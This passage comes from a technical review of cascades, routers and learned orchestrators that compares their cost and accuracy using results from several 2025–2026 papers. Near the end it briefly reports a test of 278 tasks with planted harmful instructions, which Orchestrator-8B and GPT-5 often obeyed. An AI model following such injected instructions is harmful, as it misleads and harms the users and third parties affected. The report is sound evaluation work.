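*Conformal Cascade* calculates the threshold from examples with known answers. The small model produces the set of answers that it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and the cascade accepts an answer only if it is the only one in the set. To be safe, a user who can tolerate errors on 5% of requests would allow 2.5% for each of two models. A stricter limit leaves more answers in the sets, so more requests go to the frontier model. The error rate is guaranteed only on average, over requests that resemble the examples, so the guarantee gives little protection for a rare contract that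 resembles none of them.

Two models are usually enough for a cascade. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades on five benchmarks, using a pool of eight models and nine measures of confidence. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than single models. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. Longer cascades helped on four of the five benchmarks when Bouchard simulated much better confidence scores, which suggests that poor confidence scores limit longer cascades. The extra repair stage that Sharma and Mehta propose may therefore add little.

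Whether a small loss of accuracy is worth the saving depends on what a mistake costs. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts a price on each error. Ignoring response time, it finds that the large model Qwen3 235B generally did better alone than at the end of a cascade when an error cost more than $0.10, which is far less than wrongly accusing a supplier would cost.

One exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B. It beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, including some with errors priced at $10,000, even though Llama 3.1 405B on its own was strictly worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. The accuracy formula allows for this, because a model with mediocre average accuracy can still be a good first stage if the check catches most of its mistakes. But a model with 405 billion parameters is too large for anyone who wants to run the first stage on a laptop.

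### Choosing before any model has answered

A router avoids paying for failed first attempts, but it must choose a model from the request alone. To train one, researchers give every model in the pool the same thousands of questions and record which ones it answers correctly. A program called an encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions have similar lists. The router learns to predict from these numbers how likely each model is to answer correctly.

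The router then weighs the predictions against the prices. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use the score

(1 − *λ*) × predicted chance of success − *λ* × price

where *λ* sets how much the price counts, and the router picks the model with the highest score. Suppose *λ* is 0.2 and the prices are 1 for the frontier model and 0.05 for the small one. On an ordinary invoice, with predicted chances of 95% and 80%, the frontier model scores 0.56 and the small model 0.63, so the small model gets the job. On the amended contract, with predicted chances of 90% and 30%, the frontier model wins by 0.52 to 0.23. The hard part is predicting that 30%.

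Nearest-neighbour routing is the simplest good method and needs almost no training. It looks up the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

Researchers often compare routers with an oracle, an imaginary router that uses the graded answers to pick a correct model whenever the pool contains one. For example, if two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and are both right on 50 of them, at least one is right on 90, so the oracle scores 90%. This score is an upper limit for real routers using the same pool, which have to choose a model without access to the grades.

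Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks the best model for each query. The top five methods on each benchmark were only 0.22 points apart on average. Nearest-neighbour routing came second overall, with an average accuracy of 76.95% against 77.01% for the leader.

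Most of the shortfall comes from questions that few models can answer. On RouterBench, these were 13% of the questions but accounted for 64% of the shortfall. The routers tended to pick the model with the best overall record, even when a different model would have been right. Two leading routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of questions and still have similar scores, because each succeeded about as often as the other on those questions.

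More training improved routers only a little. Lu and colleagues trained eight routers on about 300,000 questions, more than ten times as many as before, and added larger encoders and end-to-end fine-tuning. Average accuracy rose by 1.24 points to 69.38%, 13 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing reached the same accuracy with the larger dataset and encoder but no fine-tuning. The researchers suggest basing the router's choice on part of a model's attempt, which would make routers more like cascades.

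Part of the gap to the oracle cannot be closed, because the oracle also gets credit for lucky guesses. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) studied a pool of eight small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the best single model scored 60.7% and the oracle 91.3%. But if eight models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time.

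Guessing can't explain the whole gap, which was still 20 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems without answer options. The best router there gained only 1.5 points over the best single model. Across four tests, the best routers recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. In a stricter analysis of eleven policies, Shihab and colleagues could not establish that any beat the best single model. A group of small models may therefore produce the right answer much more often than a router can select it.

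A comparison with the best single model is more useful to someone deciding whether to install a router. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a pool of 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 had the best average score. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Others could not match GPT-5 at any setting. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, but it chose from a different pool that users can't change, so that figure doesn't measure the quality of its routing alone.

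The strongest router in that study was Avengers-Pro, which groups similar questions and uses the models that did best on each group. It nearly always offered the best accuracy for its cost, but it had no clear lead in the tests by Lu and colleagues, which used different pools of models and different questions. A good router can modestly improve on a single model, but routers with elaborate training have done almost no better than those that simply look up similar questions.

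Other test suites make such claims easier to check. *RouterArena* (2025) ranks three commercial routers alongside academic ones on a public leaderboard. *LLMRouter* (2026) compares more than 16 routers with two rules that require no prediction: always choosing the smallest model and always choosing the largest.

### Choosing a model at each step

These benchmarks mostly treat a task as a single request, but an agent may make a hundred model calls to complete a task. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) points out that even the benchmarks that include SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, assign one model to each bug. They therefore can't test whether a cheap model could search the files before a stronger one writes the fix.

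The best model for one role may also depend on the models in the others, because a weak plan can make a good worker model fail. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) therefore evaluates whole combinations of models. The number of combinations grows quickly. With eight candidate models and four roles, there are 4,096.

*AgentRouter* (2026) compares several existing methods on 2,400 agent runs of 4 to 12 steps, with models ranging from GPT-4o down to Llama 3 8B. A FrugalGPT cascade completed 96.8% as many tasks as GPT-4o alone and cost 44% less. The trained router RouteLLM, applied at each step, completed 94.2% as many and cost 31% less. DAAO, which estimates the difficulty of the whole task, completed 98.1% as many and cost 36% less. The models are now old, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting what a current system would save.

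*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) uses routing to decide whether to divide a task, rather than to choose a model. Before work starts, the software gives each request a complexity score from 0 to 10. The number of separate requirements counts for 25% of the score, length for 15%, and the range of subjects, the tools needed and the depth of reasoning for 20% each. Requests below a set threshold go to a single agent, and the software splits more complex ones into subtasks.

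The score depends on surface features such as word counts and keywords, so a short request would probably score low even if the problem is difficult. This routing improved results by 3.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.9% for one with 32 billion. The larger model's greater gain counts somewhat against the view that dividing tasks can make up for a model's small size. Shortening and simplifying the prompts helped the smaller model more, improving its results by 11.2%, compared with 2.4% for the larger model.

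An orchestrator can also choose a model for each subtask as it arises. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator writes each worker's instruction, selects the information it needs, and assigns it tools and a model, but does none of the work itself. To reduce costs, another model used records of earlier runs to revise the orchestrator's instructions. On GAIA this raised the success rate by 3.03 percentage points, or five of the 165 questions, and cut the average cost by 18.5%. The design of the system made a bigger difference than the choice of models. Gemini 3 Flash answered 49% of the GAIA questions in a simple ReAct loop and 80% in AOrchestra.

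In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the orchestrator's parameters instead of its instructions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those above the group's average. The orchestrator sets one intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks, assigns them to workers and looks at the results before setting the next goal.

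In a long run, it is hard to tell which decision led to success. The training software therefore goes back to a decision, tries alternatives and follows each to the end. It rewards decisions that lead to correct answers, cost less than the alternatives and produce plans that can run. Without the reward for low cost, performance fell slightly, but the workers' weighted output rose by between 24% and 82%.

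During training, the orchestrator learned to use different mixes of workers for different kinds of task. The share of calls going to the cheaper worker rose from 62% to 77% on GAIA but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

However, both workers were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the cheaper one was not smaller. One was limited to 2,048 tokens and the other to 4,096, and the researchers set the second one's price at twice the first's. The shift shows that an orchestrator can learn when a worker needs room for more text, which is easier to judge than when a problem needs a more capable model. After training, Liu and colleagues changed the pool of workers to include a 14-billion-parameter model, and the GAIA score rose from 20.5% to 23.1%. Replacing the original workers with GPT-5-mini raised it to 45.7%. The cost figures count only the text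 the workers write, leaving out the orchestrator's calls and everything the models read.

### A frontier model that delegates the legwork

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) is the most direct test of whether small models can make a frontier agent cheaper. In its system, a frontier model leads and delegates parts of the task to a smaller model on the user's own hardware. The system builds on Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, in which a main agent can already start subagents for subtasks. Delegent adds a relay that sends the main agent's calls to the frontier model and the subagents' calls to the smaller one. Neither model needs further training, so the user can replace either.

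On a coding task, the frontier model writes a brief, such as a request to find where a bug arises. A subagent starts with an empty record, searches the files, runs tests and returns a report. The frontier model reads only the report, so it doesn't have to process everything the subagent found again at each later step. On a search task, the subagent returns an answer with quotations and a confidence rating, and the software checks whether each quotation appears in the cited document. The frontier model always produces the final code or answer.

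The frontier model receives a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. The instruction also calls for reports of at most 150 words, forbids a running task list, and includes a warning to check any reported fact before relying on it for a fix.

Gu and Lin used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as the lead and tested two helpers. Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, needs a workstation graphics card, so it is too large to count as a small model here. MiniCPM5-2B has 2 billion parameters and fits on a laptop. In the baseline, GPT-6.1-Sol worked in the same software without the new instruction or a helper, and any subagents it started also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol. Both arrangements used caching. The coding tasks came from two versions of SWE-bench and from DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, and the search questions came from several collections. The costs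 in the table are OpenAI's charges as a share of the baseline cost.

| Tasks | Solved by GPT-6.1-Sol alone | With the 27B helper | With the 2B helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 | 46, at 44% of the cost | 47, at 53% |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 | 63, at 37% | 62, at 44% |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 | 29, at 33% | 30, at 34% |
| Search questions (694) | 663 | 663, at 41% | Not tested |

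The 27B helper cut the charge per DeepSWE task by 67%, from $2.11 to $0.70, and the 2B helper cut it by 66%. On search, the charge fell by 59%. These figures leave out the cost of running the helper, but renting the 27B model would add about 10 cents per DeepSWE task, bringing the total to 38% of the baseline. Success rates hardly changed. The fifty DeepSWE tasks are too few to rule out a modest drop in success, but the search result is based on far more questions.

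Delegation saves the most where the frontier model would otherwise do a lot of routine work. On coding tasks that took the frontier model fewer than 25 calls on its own, delegation cut the cost to about 60% of what the frontier model cost alone, but it made 11% of these tasks more expensive. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, it cut the cost to about a quarter. In search, the cost fell to 63% on a collection where the frontier model could extract matching lines directly from files, and to between 25% and 31% where it had to read through documents. Delegation was also slower. With the 27B helper, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

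Gu and Lin attribute about three fifths of the saving to the instruction and two fifths to the smaller model. When they gave GPT-6.1-Sol the instruction but kept its subagents on GPT-6.1-Sol, the cost on DeepSWE fell to 60% of the original. Moving the subagents to the 27B model lowered it to 33%.

That split depends on which change comes first. Without the instruction, moving the subagents to the 27B model cut the cost to 55% of the original, and adding the instruction then cut it to 33%. In this order, the 27B model accounts for two thirds of the saving. But the first comparison shows that users can cut the cost of a frontier agent by 40% on such tasks just by telling it to work more economically.

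The instruction also prevented failures. The team with the 2B helper solved 30 of the 50 DeepSWE tasks with the instruction, but only 22 without it. Savings also depend on the lead model. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it edits, and on its own it took 18 turns per task, compared with 84 for GPT-6.1-Sol. It had less routine work to hand over, so delegation reduced its cost only to 69% of the cost without delegation.

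Delegation can also cost more than it saves. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a frontier model delegated bounded coding tasks to a cheap local model and then inspected the results. In all five task categories, the frontier model cost less per verified success when it did the work itself. On a second set of tasks, delegating to a Nemotron model required about 8.6 times as much spending on the frontier model per success. Specifying the work, reviewing it and recovering from failures can take the frontier model more tokens than writing the code.

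The results probably differ because the teams delegated different work. Delegent's helpers mostly find and test things, while the frontier model writes the code. Gu and Lin also cite a study by Samway and colleagues in which cheap models were worth using to plan coding work but not to carry it out. Carrying out searches may be easier to delegate. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on selected records of searches matched a frontier subagent's accuracy while using 37% fewer tokens.

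These experiments show how to make frontier agents cheaper, but not how to replace them. Working alone on 30 of the DeepSWE tasks, Delegent's 27B helper solved five and its 2B helper none. A cascade also depends on its frontier model. In the earlier example, the small model handles 60% of requests without help, but accuracy would fall from 89% to 70% if the frontier model became unavailable.

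## ToolOrchestra: a small orchestrator that can call frontier models

Delegent puts a frontier model in charge of small helper models. ToolOrchestra reverses the roles: a small model runs the task and calls frontier models when it needs them. Researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong used this method to train Orchestrator-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) reports that the model scored higher than GPT-5 on three difficult tests at about 30% of the cost. Belcak, who led NVIDIA's position paper on small models, is a coauthor, and the work later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

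Orchestrator-8B fits on a laptop and did better than GPT-5, one of the best general agents of its day, but it could also call GPT-5. Most of its score depends on having such models available, and it mainly adds skill in using them cheaply, so the result gives the position paper less support than it first seems to.

### Models offered as tools

Orchestrator-8B treats every resource, whether a web search or GPT-5, as a tool. Each tool has a name, a written description and a list of the inputs it accepts, all in the same format. To describe a model, Su and colleagues gave it ten training tasks, then had another language model read the attempts and summarize its strengths and weaknesses. According to its summary, Qwen3-32B is good at mathematics and biology but makes mistakes with exact chemical names and sometimes gets the inputs to a function wrong.

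In the main tests, the basic tools were web search, local document search, a Python interpreter, and task-specific functions such as looking up a flight. The orchestrator could also call four general models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B) and three specialists: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for programming and two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Of these models, only the 7-billion-parameter one is small.

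The orchestrator works in the usual agent loop, choosing a tool at each turn until the task ends or reaches 50 turns. For the supplier invoices, it might search the contracts, ask Qwen3-32B to extract the prices and send the amended contract to GPT-5. It can read a cheap model's answer and ask a stronger model if the answer seems doubtful, whereas a router has to judge the difficulty of the task at the start.

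### A reward for cheap, correct answers

Su and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and trained it with GRPO. The orchestrator makes several attempts at each task, and the training software records a list of numbers for each attempt. The list contains the number of calls to each tool, a 1 or 0 for a correct or wrong final answer, the cost as a negative number, and the time taken as a negative number. The software then rescales each entry across the group of attempts:

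*m* = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The best attempt on cost therefore gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0. A second list, *P*, holds the user's preferences as weights between 0 and 1, with one weight for each entry. The reward for a correct attempt is

*R* = *P*₁*m*₁ + *P*₂*m*₂ + … + *P*ₖ*m*ₖ

and the reward for a wrong attempt is zero.

Suppose the weights are 1 for correctness, 0.5 for cost and 0 for everything else. Three attempts cost 10, 20 and 30 cents, and only the 20-cent attempt is wrong. A wrong attempt gets no reward however little it costs, so the rewards are 1.5, 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.83, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. This reinforces the 10-cent attempt strongly and the 30-cent attempt slightly, and makes the wrong attempt less likely.

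When rescaling, the software sets the correctness entry to zero if every attempt at a task is correct, because the entry is then the same for all of them. The reward for that task then depends only on cost, time and the choice of tools, so the orchestrator learns from easy tasks to save money.

ToolOrchestra handles tool preferences less well. In one example, an employee with confidential files on a company server wants to avoid outside services, so local search and two open-weight models get a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0. The reward formula then encourages extra calls as well as privacy, because a correct attempt that searches the local files ten times earns more than one that needs only two searches.

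Su and colleagues gave the orchestrator a different random selection of tools in each training example and varied their prices, to keep it from learning to favour one model. They also discarded malformed calls, invalid answers, and groups of attempts with nearly equal rewards, which teach the model little. A longer version of *ToolOrchestra*, submitted to the ICLR conference, reports that without the filter for invalid answers, the reward began to fall after about 400 training steps.

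### Training tasks with checkable results

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results software can check, and few existed for this kind of work, so Su and colleagues used language models to write them. For a field such as restaurants or railways, a model generated a database and functions for using it. It then listed things a customer might want and turned them into tasks, each with a correct sequence of function calls. Another model made the tasks harder by adding conditions. The researchers removed a task if its correct calls produced an error, if language models failed it in all eight attempts, or if it required no action.

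The resulting collection, ToolScale, has 4,063 tasks in ten fields. In one task, a restaurant customer wants to repeat last Monday's dinner on the following Wednesday, with the same dishes, party size and payment method. The solution has twelve steps, from looking up the dates to adding points to the customer's membership card.

An attempt at a ToolScale task succeeds only if it passes three checks:

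- The database ends up in the same state as it would after the correct calls.
- The orchestrator mentions any information that the task requires it to give.
- The attempt operates on all the database entries that the correct solution uses.

A polite confirmation without a booking fails the first check, and a correct booking can still fail the second if the customer isn't told something they needed to know. Both checks are much better than testing whether an answer fits a format, but they depend on the reference solution being correct. In the restaurant example, the published solution searches for free tables and chefs on Monday, although the customer asked for Wednesday. This may only be an error in the write-up, but a filter that tests whether the calls run would not catch such a mistake in the data.

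The orchestrator also trained on GeneralThought-430K, a public dataset, and GPT-5 judged whether its answers matched the correct ones. According to NVIDIA's blog post about the method, *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, training used only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts, far fewer than the paper's count for ToolScale. The researchers used 16 NVIDIA H100 processors. A well-funded university group could probably afford to repeat this, although it would also have to pay for calls to GPT-5, which was both a judge and a tool during training.

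### How it compared with GPT-5

The table gives the main results, with scores in percent. "Basic tools" means search, code and task functions. "Full pool" adds the models described above, so a row such as "GPT-5, full pool" gives the results when GPT-5 replaces the orchestrator. Costs are in US cents per task, averaged over HLE and FRAMES.

| Model in charge | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
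| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, full pool | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B, full pool | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, full pool | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, basic tools | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, full pool | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |

On the text-only questions of HLE, Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1% and GPT-5 with basic tools scored 35.1%. Orchestrator-8B cost 9.2 cents and took 8.2 minutes per task, compared with 30.2 cents and 19.8 minutes for GPT-5. The large difference in cost also appears on τ²-Bench. The two-point difference in accuracy is small, about 43 of the 2,158 questions, and the results come without margins of error, so it would be safer to describe Orchestrator-8B as "about as accurate as GPT-5" than as "better".

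The abstract also says that Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 "by a wide margin" on FRAMES and τ²-Bench, and the conference summary repeats this. The margin is wide only when GPT-5 has the full pool, with which it scored much lower. Against GPT-5 with basic tools, Orchestrator-8B leads by 2.3 points on FRAMES and 2.5 on τ²-Bench. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7% and attributed the gap to differences in implementation.

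The comparison is now out of date. The best HLE scores have roughly doubled since then, and small models have also improved. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 4B, a model half the size of Orchestrator-8B, scores 75.1% on τ²-Bench without help from other models. That is close to the 77.7% that Su and colleagues measured for GPT-5, although the test set-ups differ. It would take a new test, with current models on both sides, to show whether a small orchestrator could still match the best general agents.

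### Where the competence comes from

As the first three rows of the table show, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% on HLE with basic tools and 30.6% when it could also call the other models, both without training. Training raised the score to 37.1%. Access to other models accounts for 25.9 of the 32.4 points gained, or 80%, and training for the other 6.5. Access also accounts for 85% of the gain on FRAMES and 80% on τ²-Bench.

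As with Delegent, the split could change if the improvements were added in a different order. Su and colleagues did not report how well Orchestrator-8B does with basic tools alone, which would be the most important test for someone without access to GPT-5. Training might have improved the model's own searching and reasoning enough to help without any other models, or it might only have taught the model to use them.

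Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds, from 27.6 to 9.2 cents. The longer version of *ToolOrchestra* shows this more clearly, because it reports results for users who ask for different balances of accuracy and cost. When told to work within a limited budget, Orchestrator-8B scored 30.6% on HLE, the same as untrained Qwen3-8B, but cost 4.6 cents instead of 27.6. It also did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on the other two tests. When told to ignore cost, it scored 39.2% on HLE for 25.7 cents, which is two points higher than the 9.2-cent result at almost three times the cost.

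Smaller orchestrators did surprisingly well. Versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 32.3% and 35.6% on HLE, at 12.6 and 11.4 cents. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 8-billion-parameter one for less than half the cost, which is good evidence that training matters. The results also suggest that the orchestrator itself needs little of the expert knowledge. Qwen3-8B answered only 3.2% of HLE without tools, so a model with 1.7 billion parameters is very unlikely to answer a third of it from its own knowledge.

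### Which models did the work

Su and colleagues also counted the calls that each orchestrator made, averaged over the three tests.

| Calls per task | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Orchestrator-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Coding specialist | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mathematics specialists | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Searches | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The untrained model called GPT-5 for almost everything. Training cut those calls from 6.0 to 1.6 per task and moved some of the work to GPT-5-mini, which explains much of the saving. But two thirds of Orchestrator-8B's calls to other models still went to GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. The coding and mathematics specialists together received about one call for every three tasks. They were Qwen2.5 models, a generation older than the Qwen3 models, and the general models in the pool were probably better at coding and mathematics.

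ToolOrchestra is therefore weak evidence for pipelines of specialists. Its success came from a small general model that learned to divide work among larger general models. In its position paper, NVIDIA expected developers to prepare a small specialist for each recurring task, but ToolOrchestra hardly used the specialists it had.

*SkillOrchestra* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Salesforce, examined what GPT-5 was used for on FRAMES, which the average of 1.6 calls doesn't show. It separated the calls that search for information from those that write an answer. Orchestrator-8B sent 99.7% of the search calls to GPT-5-mini and 97.9% of the answer calls to GPT-5. Su and colleagues describe its choices as balanced, with no strong bias towards one model. That is true of the totals, but on this test the balance came from a nearly fixed rule for each type of call, which a programmer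 could have written in a few lines.

Trained orchestrators seem prone to this habit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists sending nearly all the work to one slightly above-average model among their recurring failures. *SkillOrchestra* found a more extreme case in Router-R1, another system trained by reinforcement learning, which sent 98% of its calls to a single 70-billion-parameter model. A fixed rule can still be good if one model is the best for each kind of work, but it means the orchestrator isn't judging the difficulty of each question, which is how it was supposed to save money.

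### A pool without GPT-5

Su and colleagues tested whether Orchestrator-8B could work with unfamiliar models. They replaced its pool of models with Claude Opus 4.1, a Claude Sonnet model, GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open-weight models for code, mathematics and general work. Orchestrator-8B's score fell from 37.1% to 22.0% on HLE and from 80.2% to 48.8% on τ²-Bench. It fell only slightly on FRAMES, from 76.3% to 73.8%. The average cost rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents a task, more than GPT-5 had cost with basic tools.

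The new models were weaker on these tests as well as unfamiliar, so the lower scores don't show that the orchestrator had only learned to use the old pool. Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools scored 19.8% on HLE, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. The longer version of *ToolOrchestra* attributes the general drop in scores to the better knowledge and reasoning in the original pool.

The weaker pool, rather than unfamiliarity with its models, probably explains most of the drop. Qwen3-8B had not been trained with either pool, but its HLE score still fell by 18.0 points and its τ²-Bench score by 34.0. Orchestrator-8B lost slightly less, at 15.1 and 31.4 points. If unfamiliarity had been the main problem, the trained model should have lost more than the untrained one.

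This supports the claim that the training carries over to new models, but one of the supposedly unseen models, Gemma-3-27b-it, also appears in the list of tools used in training, in a different role.

The same comparison shows how closely the team's performance tracks that of its strongest model. The next table compares Orchestrator-8B with the strongest model in each pool when that model uses basic tools. The strongest model is GPT-5 in the original pool and Claude Opus 4.1 in the new one.

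| Test | GPT-5 with basic tools | Orchestrator-8B, original pool | Opus 4.1 with basic tools | Orchestrator-8B, new pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 35.1 | 37.1 | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| FRAMES | 74.0 | 76.3 | 63.5 | 73.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 77.7 | 80.2 | 46.0 | 48.8 |

On HLE and τ²-Bench, Orchestrator-8B scored two to three points above the strongest model in each pool, whether that model was good or mediocre at the test. But on FRAMES, it scored ten points above Opus 4.1 and 39 points above untrained Qwen3-8B with the same new pool. FRAMES mostly requires finding and combining facts, so a good search strategy may make up for a weaker model, but it can't supply the expertise that HLE questions require.

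The new pool was still strong because it included Claude Opus 4.1, a frontier model at the time. Su and colleagues did not test Orchestrator-8B with only small models, so the results don't show how well such a team would do. Other researchers have since built teams entirely from small open models, while later coordinators such as the Conductor still call frontier models.

### Is allocating work a skill of its own?

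Su and colleagues argue that general ability doesn't guarantee skill at deciding which model should do what. Their best evidence is that GPT-5's score on HLE fell from 35.1% with basic tools to 21.2% when it also had the full pool. The score fell because GPT-5 handed most of the work to GPT-5-mini, which it called 5.6 times per task, compared with 2.7 calls to another copy of itself.

The pattern differed in other models and changed with the pool. Claude Opus 4.1 made 6.2 calls to GPT-5 per task, and its score rose from 19.8% to 34.6%. With the new pool, GPT-5 sent 66% of its model calls to Opus 4.1 and 25% to Sonnet. Su and colleagues conclude that developers cannot produce a good orchestrator just by prompting an existing model.

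GPT-5's instructions may partly explain its result. In a pilot study on 300 HLE questions, the prompt asked for the best results at the lowest cost, and the researchers say they used the same template as in the main tests. GPT-5 did become cheaper with the full pool, at 17.8 cents instead of 30.2. But the instructions can't fully explain the result, because Orchestrator-8B on a limited budget scored 30.6% for about a quarter of the cost, so GPT-5 was choosing poorly even if it was minimizing cost.

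A more serious doubt comes from *SkillOrchestra*, which repeated the FRAMES experiment with what it describes as the same set-up. It reports 76.3% for Orchestrator-8B, the same as the original paper, and 71.0% for untrained Qwen3-8B on a sample of 100 questions, close to the original 68.9%. But it reports 74.6% with GPT-5 as the orchestrator, instead of 57.5%. This shrinks Orchestrator-8B's lead over GPT-5 with the same pool from 19 points to less than two. Small differences in instructions or software might explain the change, but if so, GPT-5's low original score is weaker evidence that it allocates work badly. There is no similar check for HLE or τ²-Bench.

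Orchestrator-8B lost its accuracy advantage against newer frontier models, which scored slightly higher in that experiment, but it was still much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.9% at a total cost of $758, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.9% at $1,729. Orchestrator-8B cost $93.

*SkillOrchestra* also challenges the need for reinforcement learning. Its method gives Qwen3-8B a written handbook instead of training the model. To write the handbook, a language model compares successful and failed runs of the same task and names the skill that made the difference. The software then estimates how often each model succeeds at each skill and what it costs. During a task, the orchestrator identifies the skills the next step needs and picks the model with the best balance of expected success and cost.

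With the handbook, Qwen3-8B scored 84.3% on FRAMES, eight points more than Orchestrator-8B, at a cost of $73. It sent all its searches to Qwen3-32B and only 58% of its answer calls to GPT-5. This is consistent with Su and colleagues' view that a small model can learn to allocate calls, but suggests that a developer can teach it without changing its parameters. But the comparison may favour the handbook. In its separate routing experiments, *SkillOrchestra* built the handbook from a few dozen examples of each test dataset. If it did the same for FRAMES, the handbook contained advice drawn from questions very similar to the test questions, whereas Orchestrator-8B's listed training data did not include FRAMES.

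Later frontier models may allocate work better than GPT-5 did. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators of groups of agents, and GPT-5.4 was the best on six of eight tasks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smaller model in the comparison, was noticeably weaker at delegating work and combining the results. These models had no special training as orchestrators, so the comparison isn't evidence against small models trained with ToolOrchestra. It does suggest that general ability helps with allocation, and that GPT-5's difficulties in 2025 were not a permanent weakness of large models.

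### What a user gets

The researchers did not test *ToolOrchestra* on code generation or web interaction, according to its project page, though both are a large part of what people now use agents for. The three tests cover hard questions, searches for facts and customer service, which is a fair range for one system but far too narrow to show general competence. The longer version of the paper adds a test of 278 tasks that contained planted harmful instructions, such as leaving a misleading review for an airline. Orchestrator-8B resisted these instructions in only 65% of cases, and GPT-5 in 59%.

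NVIDIA's blog post presents the method as a first step towards systems that will replace "AI monoliths", its term for single large models. The experiments support a narrower claim, that a small model can decide when a large one is worth paying for. Anyone can download Orchestrator-8B, but its download page, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B*, says the model is for research and development only. The download contains only the orchestrator, so a user would also need an OpenAI account to reproduce the scores. Files from the employee's confidential server would then have to be sent to OpenAI whenever the orchestrator called GPT-5.

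## TRINITY, the Conductor and Fugu: learned coordinators of frontier models

Sakana AI, a Japanese research company, trains coordinators to get better answers from a group of frontier models than any one of them gives alone, whereas ToolOrchestra mainly made frontier models cheaper to use. Sakana published two research systems, TRINITY and the Conductor, in December 2025, and developed them into its commercial Fugu models by June 2026.

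TRINITY's coordinator has only 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest ToolOrchestra coordinator. But in all three systems frontier models do most of the work, and the coordinators usually improve on the best of those models by only a few percentage points.

### TRINITY: choosing a model and a role

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun et al., 2025) starts with Qwen3-0.6B and gives it a pool of seven models. Three are commercial: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The others are Gemma-3-27B, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Qwen3-32B, which counts twice because it can run with or without extended reasoning.

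At each turn, the coordinator reads the question and everything the other models have written so far. Before a language model picks its next word, it represents the text as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 1,024 entries in Qwen3-0.6B. TRINITY passes this hidden state to a small added layer, the head, instead of using the words Qwen3 would write. The head computes one score for each of the seven models and three roles, which takes 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 parameters. Xu and colleagues also trained some scaling factors inside Qwen3, but the total number of trained parameters stayed under 20,000.

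TRINITY has three roles. A thinker plans the solution or criticises the work so far, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision. Each role has a standard prompt, so the coordinator never writes instructions. In one example, a thinker broke down a depreciation problem, a worker did the calculation and a verifier checked it. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer, or after five turns. The verifier comes from the same pool as the other models, and it may accept a wrong answer. TRINITY can't run tools, so it can answer questions but can't act as an agent.

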